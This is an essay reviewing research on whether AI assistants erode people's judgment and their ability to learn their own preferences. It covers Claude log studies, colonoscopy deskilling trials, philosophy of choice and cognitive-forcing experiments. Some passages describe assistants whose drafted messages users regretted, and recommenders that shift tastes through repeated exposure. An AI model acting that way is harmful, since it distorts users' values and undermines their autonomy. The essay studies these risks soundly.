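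These rates are approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating in all but the severe cases.

In conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion, nearly all users asked Claude for moral verdicts, often with questions such as "am I wrong". Most often, they wanted a judgment of someone else in their lives, such as a partner. These conversations could affect how well people learn to judge others, but they offer little evidence about whether people learn their own tastes.

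### Why the logs could miss changed values

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". Signs of such action distortion appeared in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270, and signs of reality distortion in 0.048%, or about 720. The researchers found no case in which value judgment distortion had demonstrably happened, although nearly 7,900 conversations had moderate or severe potential for it.

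They warn against taking this as evidence that it didn't happen, because their method could detect it only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message to an ex-partner may get an angry reply within the hour and return to complain. A change in what someone cares about seldom has such an obvious result, and they might notice it years later or never. If they have fully adopted the new values, they will also judge the outcome by those values and may be happy with it.

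Suppose one in ten of those 7,900 conversations distorted the user's values, and one in 1,000 of the affected users said so before the conversation ended. The researchers would find about 0.8 cases on average, and would have a 45% chance of finding none. A count of zero is therefore compatible with hundreds of real cases.

Signs of value judgment distortion did appear in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users chose which conversations to rate, so the sample probably overrepresents extreme ones. They rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more positively than average. They gave below-average ratings when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that their actions or value judgments had actually been distorted. A thumbs up given during a conversation is therefore poor evidence that the advice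 suited the user's values.

In the same sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell why. Users may send fewer complaints as models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample even if people have them no more often.

The study also didn't measure whether people had lost any ability. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked "am I wrong?" could answer that question alone months later. They treat deskilling as a separate matter, and point out that someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars isn't necessarily less able to live by their values.

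### Doctors before and after AI

Hospital records can show how people perform without AI once they are used to having it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors in Poland. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. This finding concerns a professional skill with right answers rather than preferences.

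A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop, because other things may have changed at the same time. The detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas. If 40% of patients have them and doctors find them in 71% of those patients, the rate is 28.4%. If only 31.5% of the next group have them, the rate falls to 22.4% even if doctors still find them in 71% of those patients. Following similar clinics that didn't yet have AI over the same months would have helped separate these explanations. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof of deskilling.

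Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial and not found it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more.

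| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results without AI differed reliably between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. This barely excludes a drop as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different growths.

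The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors kept gaining experience during the roughly year and a half between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Detection rates also varied greatly with the type of patient. In the first two periods, doctors found polyps in 56% of people having check-ups because of earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of people with inflammatory bowel disease. The researchers adjusted for such differences as far as they could.

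The Polish study also tested doctors while they were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian study tested them after they had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is helping them. If that habit carries over to the next patient they examine without AI, doctors could miss more adenomas without having forgotten how to recognise one.

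A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after hospitals introduced it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, though three years of practice might explain that. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of new methods for detecting the disease, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

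### What people say they want to keep

Surveys can collect information that logs and hospital records don't contain, such as how much effort people believe they put into thinking. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information. Those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking.

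Confidence in AI may lead people to think less, or people may trust AI most on tasks that need little thought. The survey concerns judgment but didn't test it. The research on desirable difficulties also showed that people are poor at using effort to judge how much they are learning. A worker who reports less effort might be learning less, or might have stopped wasting effort on something they already know how to do.

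In the delegation survey by Wheeler and colleagues, the amount of automation people wanted varied widely by task. On a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (handing over the whole task), the average answer was 2.4 for both travel and communication, but 1.5 for mental health and emotional support. People wanted no automation in 32% of answers about mental health, compared with 10% for travel.

They were slightly less likely still to refuse help with learning and developing skills, where under 10% of answers rejected automation entirely. This fits either view of AI help, since an AI tutor and an AI that does the homework both count as automation.

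Each additional point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with wanting 0.47 points more automation, while each additional point of worry about losing fulfilment went with wanting only 0.08 points less. People who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more automation than those who hadn't. They might have grown used to the help, or tried it because they never wanted to do the task themselves.

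When Wheeler and colleagues asked people to describe the help they wanted in their own words, 48% of answers were requests for the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. Only 9% included an explicit right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did, though other respondents may have taken that right for granted.

In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people were most willing to hand over a task completely when it involved communication, where full delegation made up 25% of answers. Yet the users in the Claude logs who regretted acting on its help had mostly sent messages that Claude wrote or coached. The survey tasks may have been more routine than a message to an ex-partner, but people may also struggle to predict which messages they will wish they had written themselves. The respondents were imagining future help, and nearly two-thirds of them had a positive view of AI. The survey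 covers only preferences about delegation.

Young people may have the most to gain or lose because they are making many decisions for the first time. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to use it that way. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who ask AI for advice probably also have a friend they could ask.

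The 68% figure doesn't distinguish between asking which university to choose and asking what to consider when choosing one. In the ThoughtTrace data, people aged 34 and under made oracle requests more often than older people. The donated histories showed the same pattern, but the sample was too small to be sure of it.

A before-and-after comparison like the one used with the Polish doctors wouldn't reveal much about these young people, because a 16-year-old who has always asked AI how to handle an argument may have no earlier skill to compare with. Researchers would need to follow similar teenagers who use AI in different ways and test how well each group handles an argument without help.

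## Arguments over whether people need to learn their own preferences

Suppose researchers followed those teenagers for ten years and found that the ones who let AI choose for them knew their own tastes less well but were just as happy. People would still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. The case for concern needs four claims:

- People can learn or form some of their values only by choosing and living with the result.
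- An assistant that acts early reduces how much of this they do.
- Nothing else makes up for the loss.
- The loss matters even if the person is satisfied.

Most of the arguments in this section concern values and preferences, but a few also concern judgment. "Values" here means what a person cares about, such as family life or music, and one value can shape many preferences. Whether assistants lead people to make fewer choices themselves, and whether something else makes up for it, are empirical questions. How people come to have values is partly empirical and partly philosophical, because it depends on what makes a value someone's own. No experiment could settle whether the loss matters if the person is satisfied, because that is a question about what is good.

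### Learning by living and learning by choosing

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can learn some values only by living them. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines Dracula offering to make you a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but that you can't understand why until you become one too. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it and it changes what they care about. Having a child or emigrating can be transformative. Friends can describe their own experience of parenthood, but that doesn't tell you what yours will be like.

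Other philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some idea of what being a parent is like. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that people can often use such resemblances to estimate how much they would want a new experience. Paul replies that if Harman already knew enough, parenthood wouldn't have been transformative for Harman. Even if the critics are right, people need earlier experiences to compare the new one with, and an AI assistant could increase or reduce the number they have.

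Paul's argument is about having an experience, not choosing it. The newcomer would still find out what a job was like if the assistant accepted it for them. Paul also thinks new foods and books matter much less, because people can try them and move on.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference "only in making a choice". Someone who follows custom just because it is the custom, he wrote, "gains no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best". He compared these faculties to muscles, which improve only with use, and feared that people who never followed their own nature would end up with no nature to follow.

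Mill gave no evidence for the word "only", and the comics study found no clear sign that people who chose for themselves remembered their tastes better. Mill's comparison with muscles may suit judgment better than taste. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings, so a tool that makes a beginner's attempts for them removes the activity they would have learned from. They acknowledge that no randomised trial has yet tested this over years.

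The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people acquire values by working toward them, not passively or by simply deciding to. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard describes a student who wants to love classical music but doesn't yet know what is good about it. The student can't just decide to love it, so they take classes, copy people who already love it, and listen to music they don't yet enjoy. Callard calls this aspiration. The student's reason for listening is partly something they already want, such as a good grade, and partly a value they can't yet fully grasp. Callard calls this a proleptic reason.

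If Callard is right, an assistant could harm the student by identifying their current tastes perfectly. It might stop playing string quartets because the student skips them, which would end the student's attempt to learn to like them. But the theory is controversial. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, calls it "more baffling than enlightening" and objects that Callard's examples involve people who respect their pursuits but don't actually want to do them. Callard also admits to not yet having an argument that people can never acquire values passively.

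### When choosing creates a reason

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, describes choices in which deciding does something that experience can't. Suppose one of the newcomer's job offers is at a clinic, where they could help people, and the other is at a research institute, where they could pursue the truth. Neither seems better overall. They aren't exactly equal either, because if they were, an extra $10 a year from the clinic would make it the better offer, and it doesn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", and Villiger calls the decision a hard choice.

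On Chang's account, the newcomer can drift into one job or commit to it. They might commit to the clinic by resolving to become someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. That commitment gives them a new reason to prefer the clinic.

Villiger thinks AI can help people commit, either by prompting them to reflect or by suggesting a reason that they recognise and adopt. Simply doing what a chatbot recommends wouldn't count as committing. AI can't easily detect these commitments from behaviour. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it. An assistant may therefore mistake a decision that was the person's to make for a fact about their tastes.

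This is the clearest case of an assistant removing something by choosing first, because the newcomer can't get the commitment just by working at the clinic. But the case depends on the options really being on a par. Some philosophers think that in hard choices one option is best but we don't know which, or that "better" is too vague to apply.

### Whether early action reduces choosing

People have always relied on parents, friends and guides. Mill complained that people in his time chose only among "things commonly done". If someone new to a city would otherwise have copied a colleague's list of restaurants, they give up very little choosing by using an assistant.

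Mill accepted that other people's experience is evidence, but gave three reasons not to follow it automatically. Their experience may be too narrow or they may have misinterpreted it, what suits them may not suit you, and following custom just because it is custom develops none of your faculties. A good assistant could do better than custom on the first two, since it can draw on many people's experience and fit its advice to one person, but this doesn't answer the third objection, that people need practice in using their own judgment.

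Callard thinks people need a lot of help to acquire new values. DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self* quotes Callard's book describing aspirants as "characteristically needy people" because they know their grasp of what is valuable is incomplete. But a student whose music teacher recommends a quartet still has to listen to it, so relying on teachers doesn't show that handing over the whole activity is harmless.

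How much an assistant takes away also depends on which steps it handles. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason explains that Callard sees deciding to have a child as only one part of a longer change, which also includes imagining being a parent and spending time with children. An assistant that settled the final decision might therefore take away less than one that made all this preparation seem unnecessary.

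A friend might recommend a restaurant once a month, whereas an assistant can book one every Friday and choose films and flats as well. The experiments on films and books showed that agents can narrow what people get, but they did not show whether people who use agents make fewer choices overall. Finding out would require counting the decisions people make with and without an assistant, including any new ones the assistant brings to their attention.

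### Whether something else makes up for it

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that making people choose can burden their limited capacity for careful thought. He often defends default rules, which determine what happens if someone makes no choice. The New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice*, a review of his book on the subject, explains that defaults can take care of less important matters so that people can concentrate on others.

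If the newcomer saves an hour a week by delegating restaurant choices and spends it visiting flats, they may learn more about themselves than they would have from choosing restaurants. But they might spend the hour on something that teaches them nothing about their tastes. Small choices may also be a low-risk way to practise for large ones, since a bad dinner does much less harm than a bad flat. The finding that saving one list of words helps people remember another is only weak evidence that people who let an assistant choose their restaurants will choose their flats more carefully.

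The assistant might also predict the newcomer's tastes, so the newcomer wouldn't need to learn them. Villiger argues that accepting a good recommendation can be rational in easy choices, where the options can in principle be ranked. It may be better to watch a good film now than to spend the evening looking for a better one.

But as in the bandit models, the assistant has to learn those tastes from how the person responds. It can remember and analyze the responses for them. A diner who never thinks about food still provides evidence by leaving half the lamb. So an assistant can serve people well even if they don't know their own tastes, as long as they keep having experiences and reacting to them.

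Those reactions might also become less informative. If Mill is right that people exercise "discriminative feeling" only by choosing, someone who delegates their choices for long enough may find it harder to tell a good meal from a very good one. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the same dishes twice, a week apart, and checking whether those who had delegated their meal choices for months rated them less consistently.

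When a kind of experience is new to someone, the assistant has none of their past reactions to it to learn from. Villiger discusses a proposal by Earp and colleagues for a program that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want, from data about other people and from the patient's own emails and posts. A similar program might predict whether someone would value parenthood from how many baby videos they watch. But this prediction requires a rule connecting watching baby videos to enjoying parenthood, and that rule has to come from other people. The program could instead use a rule from the person's own past, such as that they usually enjoy what they write about warmly, but their past doesn't include being a parent.

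Villiger concludes that AI can't make such choices rational, because the values it predicts aren't the person's own values for that experience. This seems too strong if the aim is only to make a useful prediction. Forecasts about people are often based on what happened to others, and some are good, but it can be hard to find the right people to compare with. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Moss, half of the people who experience childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do, so the 50% figure could mislead someone who plans to decline one. An assistant with enough data might find the more relevant group when a friend couldn't, but there could always be a narrower group with a different result.

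Even if someone had an accurate prediction of how parenthood would change their values, they would still have to decide how much weight to give their present values relative to their future ones. Villiger points out that AI can't find the answer in data.

### When a taste is worth learning

Learning one's own preferences is sometimes not worth the effort. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein argues that whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm a mistake would do. But he also accepts, in the paper's abstract, that the value of learning and developing one's own preferences may favour choosing. Metapsychology's review of his later book of the same name lists "learning is not important" among the conditions under which he prefers defaults.

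A simple calculation can show when learning is important. Suppose the newcomer will make N more choices of some kind. If they learn their own taste, there is a chance p each time that they will choose better than the assistant would, by an average of g points. If learning costs C points, the net gain is

N × p × g − C.

Suppose the newcomer loses 10 points, in effort and disappointing cups, while learning which coffee they like. They then improve on the assistant's choice one time in four, by 2 points, for an average gain of 0.5 points per bag. They need 20 bags to make up the loss, which takes 40 weeks if they buy a bag every two weeks. Someone leaving the city after six months would buy only 13 bags and end up 3.5 points worse off for having learned.

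Learning is less worthwhile when the assistant is better. If the newcomer could improve on the assistant's choice only one time in 20, they would need to buy 100 bags, over nearly four years, to break even. For rare purchases, learning is worthwhile only if each choice matters much more. If learning about sofas also means giving up 10 points, and improves the choice by 20 points one time in four, the newcomer would break even after two sofas, but they might buy those ten years apart, and their taste could change in between.

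People rarely know these numbers in advance. Villiger discusses a similar problem, how long to look for a film, and suggests varying the search time and noticing whether longer searches lead to better choices. The newcomer could likewise choose their own coffee now and then and see whether they prefer it.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits of learning. What the newcomer learns about coffee might help them choose other things, and would be worth more if they lost access to the assistant. In *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing Often* (2017), Sunstein adds that it matters whether people find choosing a burden or a pleasure. The calculation doesn't work for transformative choices such as parenthood, because nobody can fill in g beforehand and becoming a parent may change what the points measure.

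### If the person is satisfied

Mill accepted that someone might be "guided in some good path" without using their own judgment, but asked what they would be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them. The example shows that Mill cared about what people become as well as the results they get. But because it is about replacing people, it doesn't show that someone who lets an assistant choose their dinners has lost anything important.

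This distinction matters more as assistants improve. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that AI "choice engines" could help people overcome missing information and bias while preserving their autonomy. In reply, Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. If the only reason to let people choose is that they know best what is good for them, that reason disappears once an assistant can identify this more accurately. Even if the assistant is never wrong, someone who also values choosing for its own sake can still object to it.

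*Who are you?*, a paper on transformative experience, questions Paul's assumption that rational mastery over one's life is an ideal for everybody. Someone might reasonably care more about their family or their faith than about making every decision themselves. Sunstein argues that it can be paternalistic to make people choose when they would rather not.

That is a good objection to banning such assistants or forcing the newcomer to pick restaurants. But it doesn't show that they lose nothing by delegating, since people are free to give up things that are good for them. The wish to delegate is also a preference, and people can be wrong about it. Someone who has chosen flats for years knows roughly what they are handing over, but a nineteen-year-old who has always had an assistant may not.

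### Which influences are legitimate

Music teachers and advertisers both try to change what people like, but most people find the teacher's influence more acceptable. Villiger describes how a recommender could end up acting more like the advertiser. The recommender can become more accurate by learning what someone likes, or by showing them the same kind of film until they come to like it, since people tend to like things more after repeated exposure.

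In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should limit how the systems do it. They propose five limits, which the examples in the table apply to the newcomer.

| Limit | What it asks of the assistant | How an assistant might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set people's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values | It books expensive nights out for someone saving for a home |
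| Reflective endorsement | Act in ways people will still support when they look back | It steers them to a suburb, and they later wish it hadn't |
| Bounded influence | Don't move preferences too far or too fast | It turns a mild liking for Italian food into a strong one |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't worsen factual mistakes that affect preferences | It exaggerates the crime rate in an area they might have liked |
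| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep options open when it's unclear what people want | It arranges a three-year lease before they know if they like the city |

People's later approval of a change in their preferences is a weak test by itself, because the change can produce the approval. In Paul's thought experiment, everyone who becomes a vampire is delighted to be one. Bounded influence is meant to catch some of these cases by comparing people's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as having no assistant.

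Suppose the newcomer would have chosen Italian food 40% of the time without the assistant, but with it they choose Italian 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of the time in four successive months. The gaps are 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points, for a total of 50. If the limits were 40 points in total and 20 in any month, the assistant would exceed only the total limit.

Kanwal and Tran intend the monthly limit to control the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap at each moment. It would allow a sudden jump of 20 points in the first month. The formula also compares average outcomes. If the first few bookings were equally likely to make the newcomer love Italian food or put them off it for good, the average might not change, even though the assistant had a large influence either way.

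An earlier proposal, by Carroll and colleagues, is stricter. It accepts an assistant's behaviour only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, according to every set of preferences in the model. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so an assistant that followed the rule would probably do nothing very often. The rule could exclude Callard's music lessons, because the student who just wants a free afternoon is not glad of them, even though the student who comes to love quartets is.

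Kanwal and Tran accept that setting limits requires value judgments and that theirs aren't the only reasonable ones. They also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. For education, they suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison. For the newcomer, it might be a friend who knows the city well, who would also change what the newcomer likes.

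## Assistants designed to keep people learning

Designers can make an assistant ask people what they want before it suggests anything, as a friend who knows the city might ask a newcomer what they feel like eating before naming a restaurant. They can also make it explain the options, keep its suggestions easy to check, or withhold the answer. Most tests of these designs concern judgment on tasks with right answers, and those that concern preferences mostly use simulated people.

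### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts people so that they think about advice instead of quickly accepting it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacing the wrong one in the rest.

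Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people either chose before seeing the suggestion and could then change their minds, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers analysed results from 199 people. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
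|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 64% of the time when they saw them immediately, and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The designs helped, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals it got wrong.

The forcing designs also didn't improve results overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Losses from doubting good advice may have offset most of the gains from doubting bad advice. The three designs didn't differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. It also didn't test anyone after taking the AI away.

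People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They were also slightly less keen to use them often, though that difference could be due to chance. Across all the designs, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the ones they liked and trusted least.

The effects also depended on need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, people above the median on this trait found both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. But the people who enjoyed thinking hard also liked the forcing designs less, so the users who would gain most from such an assistant might be the first to stop using it.

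Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people predicted violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. So if an assistant says a rent is fair, links to three similar flats on the same street may protect the newcomer better than a long argument.

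### Early or late access

People don't always have time to think first. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents of varying trustworthiness and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic issue. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all.

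With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, people who started alone wrote better ones and remembered more of the documents. The extra time helped people who started alone a great deal but did little for the others. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so those with early access probably wouldn't have noticed its drawbacks.

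The memory result is closer to a test of learning than the essay result, because some people were still using the chatbot when they finished their essays. The experiment concerns judgment, and it suggests that the newcomer may do best to ask the assistant straight away if they have an hour to accept a flat, but should read the listings first if they have a week.

Early help can still produce better work. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), proposals from teams that could use AI while searching for ideas had an average creativity rating of 4.88, compared with 4.52 for teams that could use it only when selecting ideas and 4.39 for teams without it. The ratings don't measure what team members could do afterwards. Zhi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on learning by Kumar and others, in which AI explanations helped mathematics students most on a test if they had tried the practice problems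 first.

### Questioning the plan

When an agent does a long task, the user may have no single answer to guess beforehand. Many agents instead show a plan and ask for approval. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make people examine the plan before they approve the work. The 214 participants did writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some worked out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

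The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, and they didn't make the task more mentally demanding. But users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between these designs by asking its users would probably pick the wrong one. Asking both kinds of question may have been useless or even harmful.

The experiment tested people's judgment of an AI's work, but the method might also help with preferences. Suppose an assistant plans to shortlist flats for a newcomer within 20 minutes of their office. If it asks them what the plan assumes, they may realise that the plan prioritises a short commute over a second bedroom, and that they have never decided whether they agree.

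### Choosing the help by computer

An assistant could also vary its help according to the person and the problem. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions lead to the most reward, to choose what help to give. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with a goal such as becoming more flexible. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help only on request.

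The researchers defined the reward as

r = (1 − λ)p + λd,

where p is 1 if the person gets the current question right, d is 1 if they later answer a question on the same topic correctly without AI, and λ is the weight given to learning. Suppose a recommendation gives someone an 80% chance of being right now and a 50% chance later, while an explanation alone gives them 65% now and 60% later. The expected rewards are 0.8 − 0.3λ and 0.65 − 0.05λ, so the system should hold back the recommendation only if λ is above 0.6. The mathematics can't say what λ should be, and a hospital, an employee and an employer might each choose a different value.

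To train the system, Buçinca and colleagues collected decisions from 142 people who received different kinds of help at random. The system sorted the decisions into 64 possible situations based on the topic, whether the AI was right, how much the person seemed to know and how much they enjoyed thinking. For each situation, it estimated which kind of help would earn the most reward over time.

They then ran experiments with 316 and 964 people. In both, the version trained for accuracy led to more correct decisions than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups did better than the AI alone. For example, one group was right 77% of the time using an AI that was right 73% of the time. But the system had information about when the AI was wrong, and often withheld its help in those cases. A real assistant can only estimate when it is wrong, so it would probably improve accuracy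 by less.

Learning was much harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, people who enjoyed thinking less did better on the unaided questions after using the version trained for learning than after the one trained for accuracy. But they did no better than people who had always seen recommendations and explanations. In the larger experiment, the version trained for learning had no reliable advantage for anyone.

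Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the larger experiment gave people too little practice, since it had 15 practice questions instead of 21. The explanations also stated facts about exercises without showing how to weigh competing considerations. A person might learn that pilates improves flexibility and still not know whether flexibility matters more than someone's preference for exercising outdoors.

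In the larger experiment, people who got less enjoyment from thinking learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed the AI's misleading hints more often. This complicates the case for cognitive forcing, because resisting bad advice is different from learning. A design that reduces over-reliance, as the forcing designs did with the meals, may or may not teach people anything.

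Help on request also has a problem, because some people may use it too little and others too much. People who got less enjoyment from thinking opened the help only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. The chess students asked for help more and more often, until it hindered their learning.

In a later manuscript, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), Buçinca and colleagues say they know of only one kind of help that a study has shown to improve learning in such tasks, which is explanation without a recommendation. An algorithm that chooses between kinds of help can't do much for learning if so few of them improve it. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) presented the journal version in 2026 as an AI that adjusts to each user. Its account gives the same numbers of participants and reports gains in accuracy, so there doesn't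 appear to be a new test of learning. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues also personalise the form of help in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, but they do so to improve decisions.

### Helping people form preferences

The tasks in those experiments all had right answers, but CoPref, Saracay and colleagues' model of shoppers, concerns preferences. It sorts features into those the assistant can just ask about, those that need examples and those that need an explanation. In their sweater study, only gender belonged to the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't use one fixed list of features to explain.

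Saracay and colleagues built a test called CoShop on this model, with simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. After the conversation, the assistant researches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one using only the preferences they have formed so far. This is the test on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 94.3% to 27.6%.

The transcripts help explain the low scores. No model explained technical features without being asked, so shoppers never formed the preferences that depended on those explanations. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear. For clothes, the right item was among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but shoppers picked it only 56% of the time. When the researchers gave shoppers all their preferences and full descriptions of the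 recommended items, the shoppers' picks were better than the assistants' first choices.

Saracay and colleagues then replaced the assistants' descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share of preferences that simulated shoppers formed rose from 44% to 61%, and correct choices rose from 36% to 46%. This suggests that the assistants had left out useful information. But a simulated shopper forms a preference as soon as the assistant mentions a feature in the right way, and never forgets or changes it. The clothing catalogue has 77 features, and a real shopper who had to read about dozens of them for each coat might give up.

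*ACCORD* (2026), another test with simulated users, includes preferences that arise only when the assistant mentions something new. For example, a runner may not know that shoes can have carbon-fibre plates, but want them once the assistant shows them a pair. The best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.80 out of 1 in the shopping tasks on preferences it could learn by asking, but 0.23 on those that arose only after it mentioned something new. It met all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Instructing the models to consider what they were unsure about before each step didn't reliably help.

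Newer models may do better on both tests, but higher scores wouldn't show that people had learned about themselves. To test that, researchers would have to send real shoppers to an unfamiliar shop without the assistant and check months later whether they were still glad of the clothes they chose. Descriptions can also teach people only so much about their own taste. Assistants give people direct experience when they book unfamiliar restaurants or separate things people usually combine, such as food and live music.

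### Suggestions people can evaluate

A user who approves something they can't evaluate gets little practice at deciding. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that allows for how hard its suggestions are to evaluate. The chance that a person accepts a suggestion is

σ(κ[v − ρg(d)]).

Here v is how much better the suggestion is for the person than what they have now, d is how different it is, and g(d) is the effort of evaluating a suggestion that different. The number ρ is how much that effort puts the person off, and κ is how decisively they respond. The function σ turns the result into a probability, and a result of zero gives 50%.

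Suppose the assistant is revising the newcomer's plan for where to live. Each step away from the current plan improves it by 1, and the effort a change takes grows with the square of the number of steps. If κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the newcomer accepts a one-step change 62% of the time, a two-step change 50% of the time and a three-step change 18% of the time, even though the three-step change would improve the plan most.

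In this example, the assistant learns most about ρ by suggesting a change of about three steps, which the newcomer will probably refuse. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad assumptions, the person is always more likely to reject than accept the suggestion that reveals most about ρ. An assistant that only tries to get approval therefore misses useful information about the user.

One assistant looks two suggestions ahead and considers what it would learn from each possible response. In a simulated task where evaluating suggestions was costly, it led users to their preferred goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the best of the simpler methods. An assistant that knew everything about the user succeeded 99% of the time. When suggestions were easier to evaluate, the method had no advantage.

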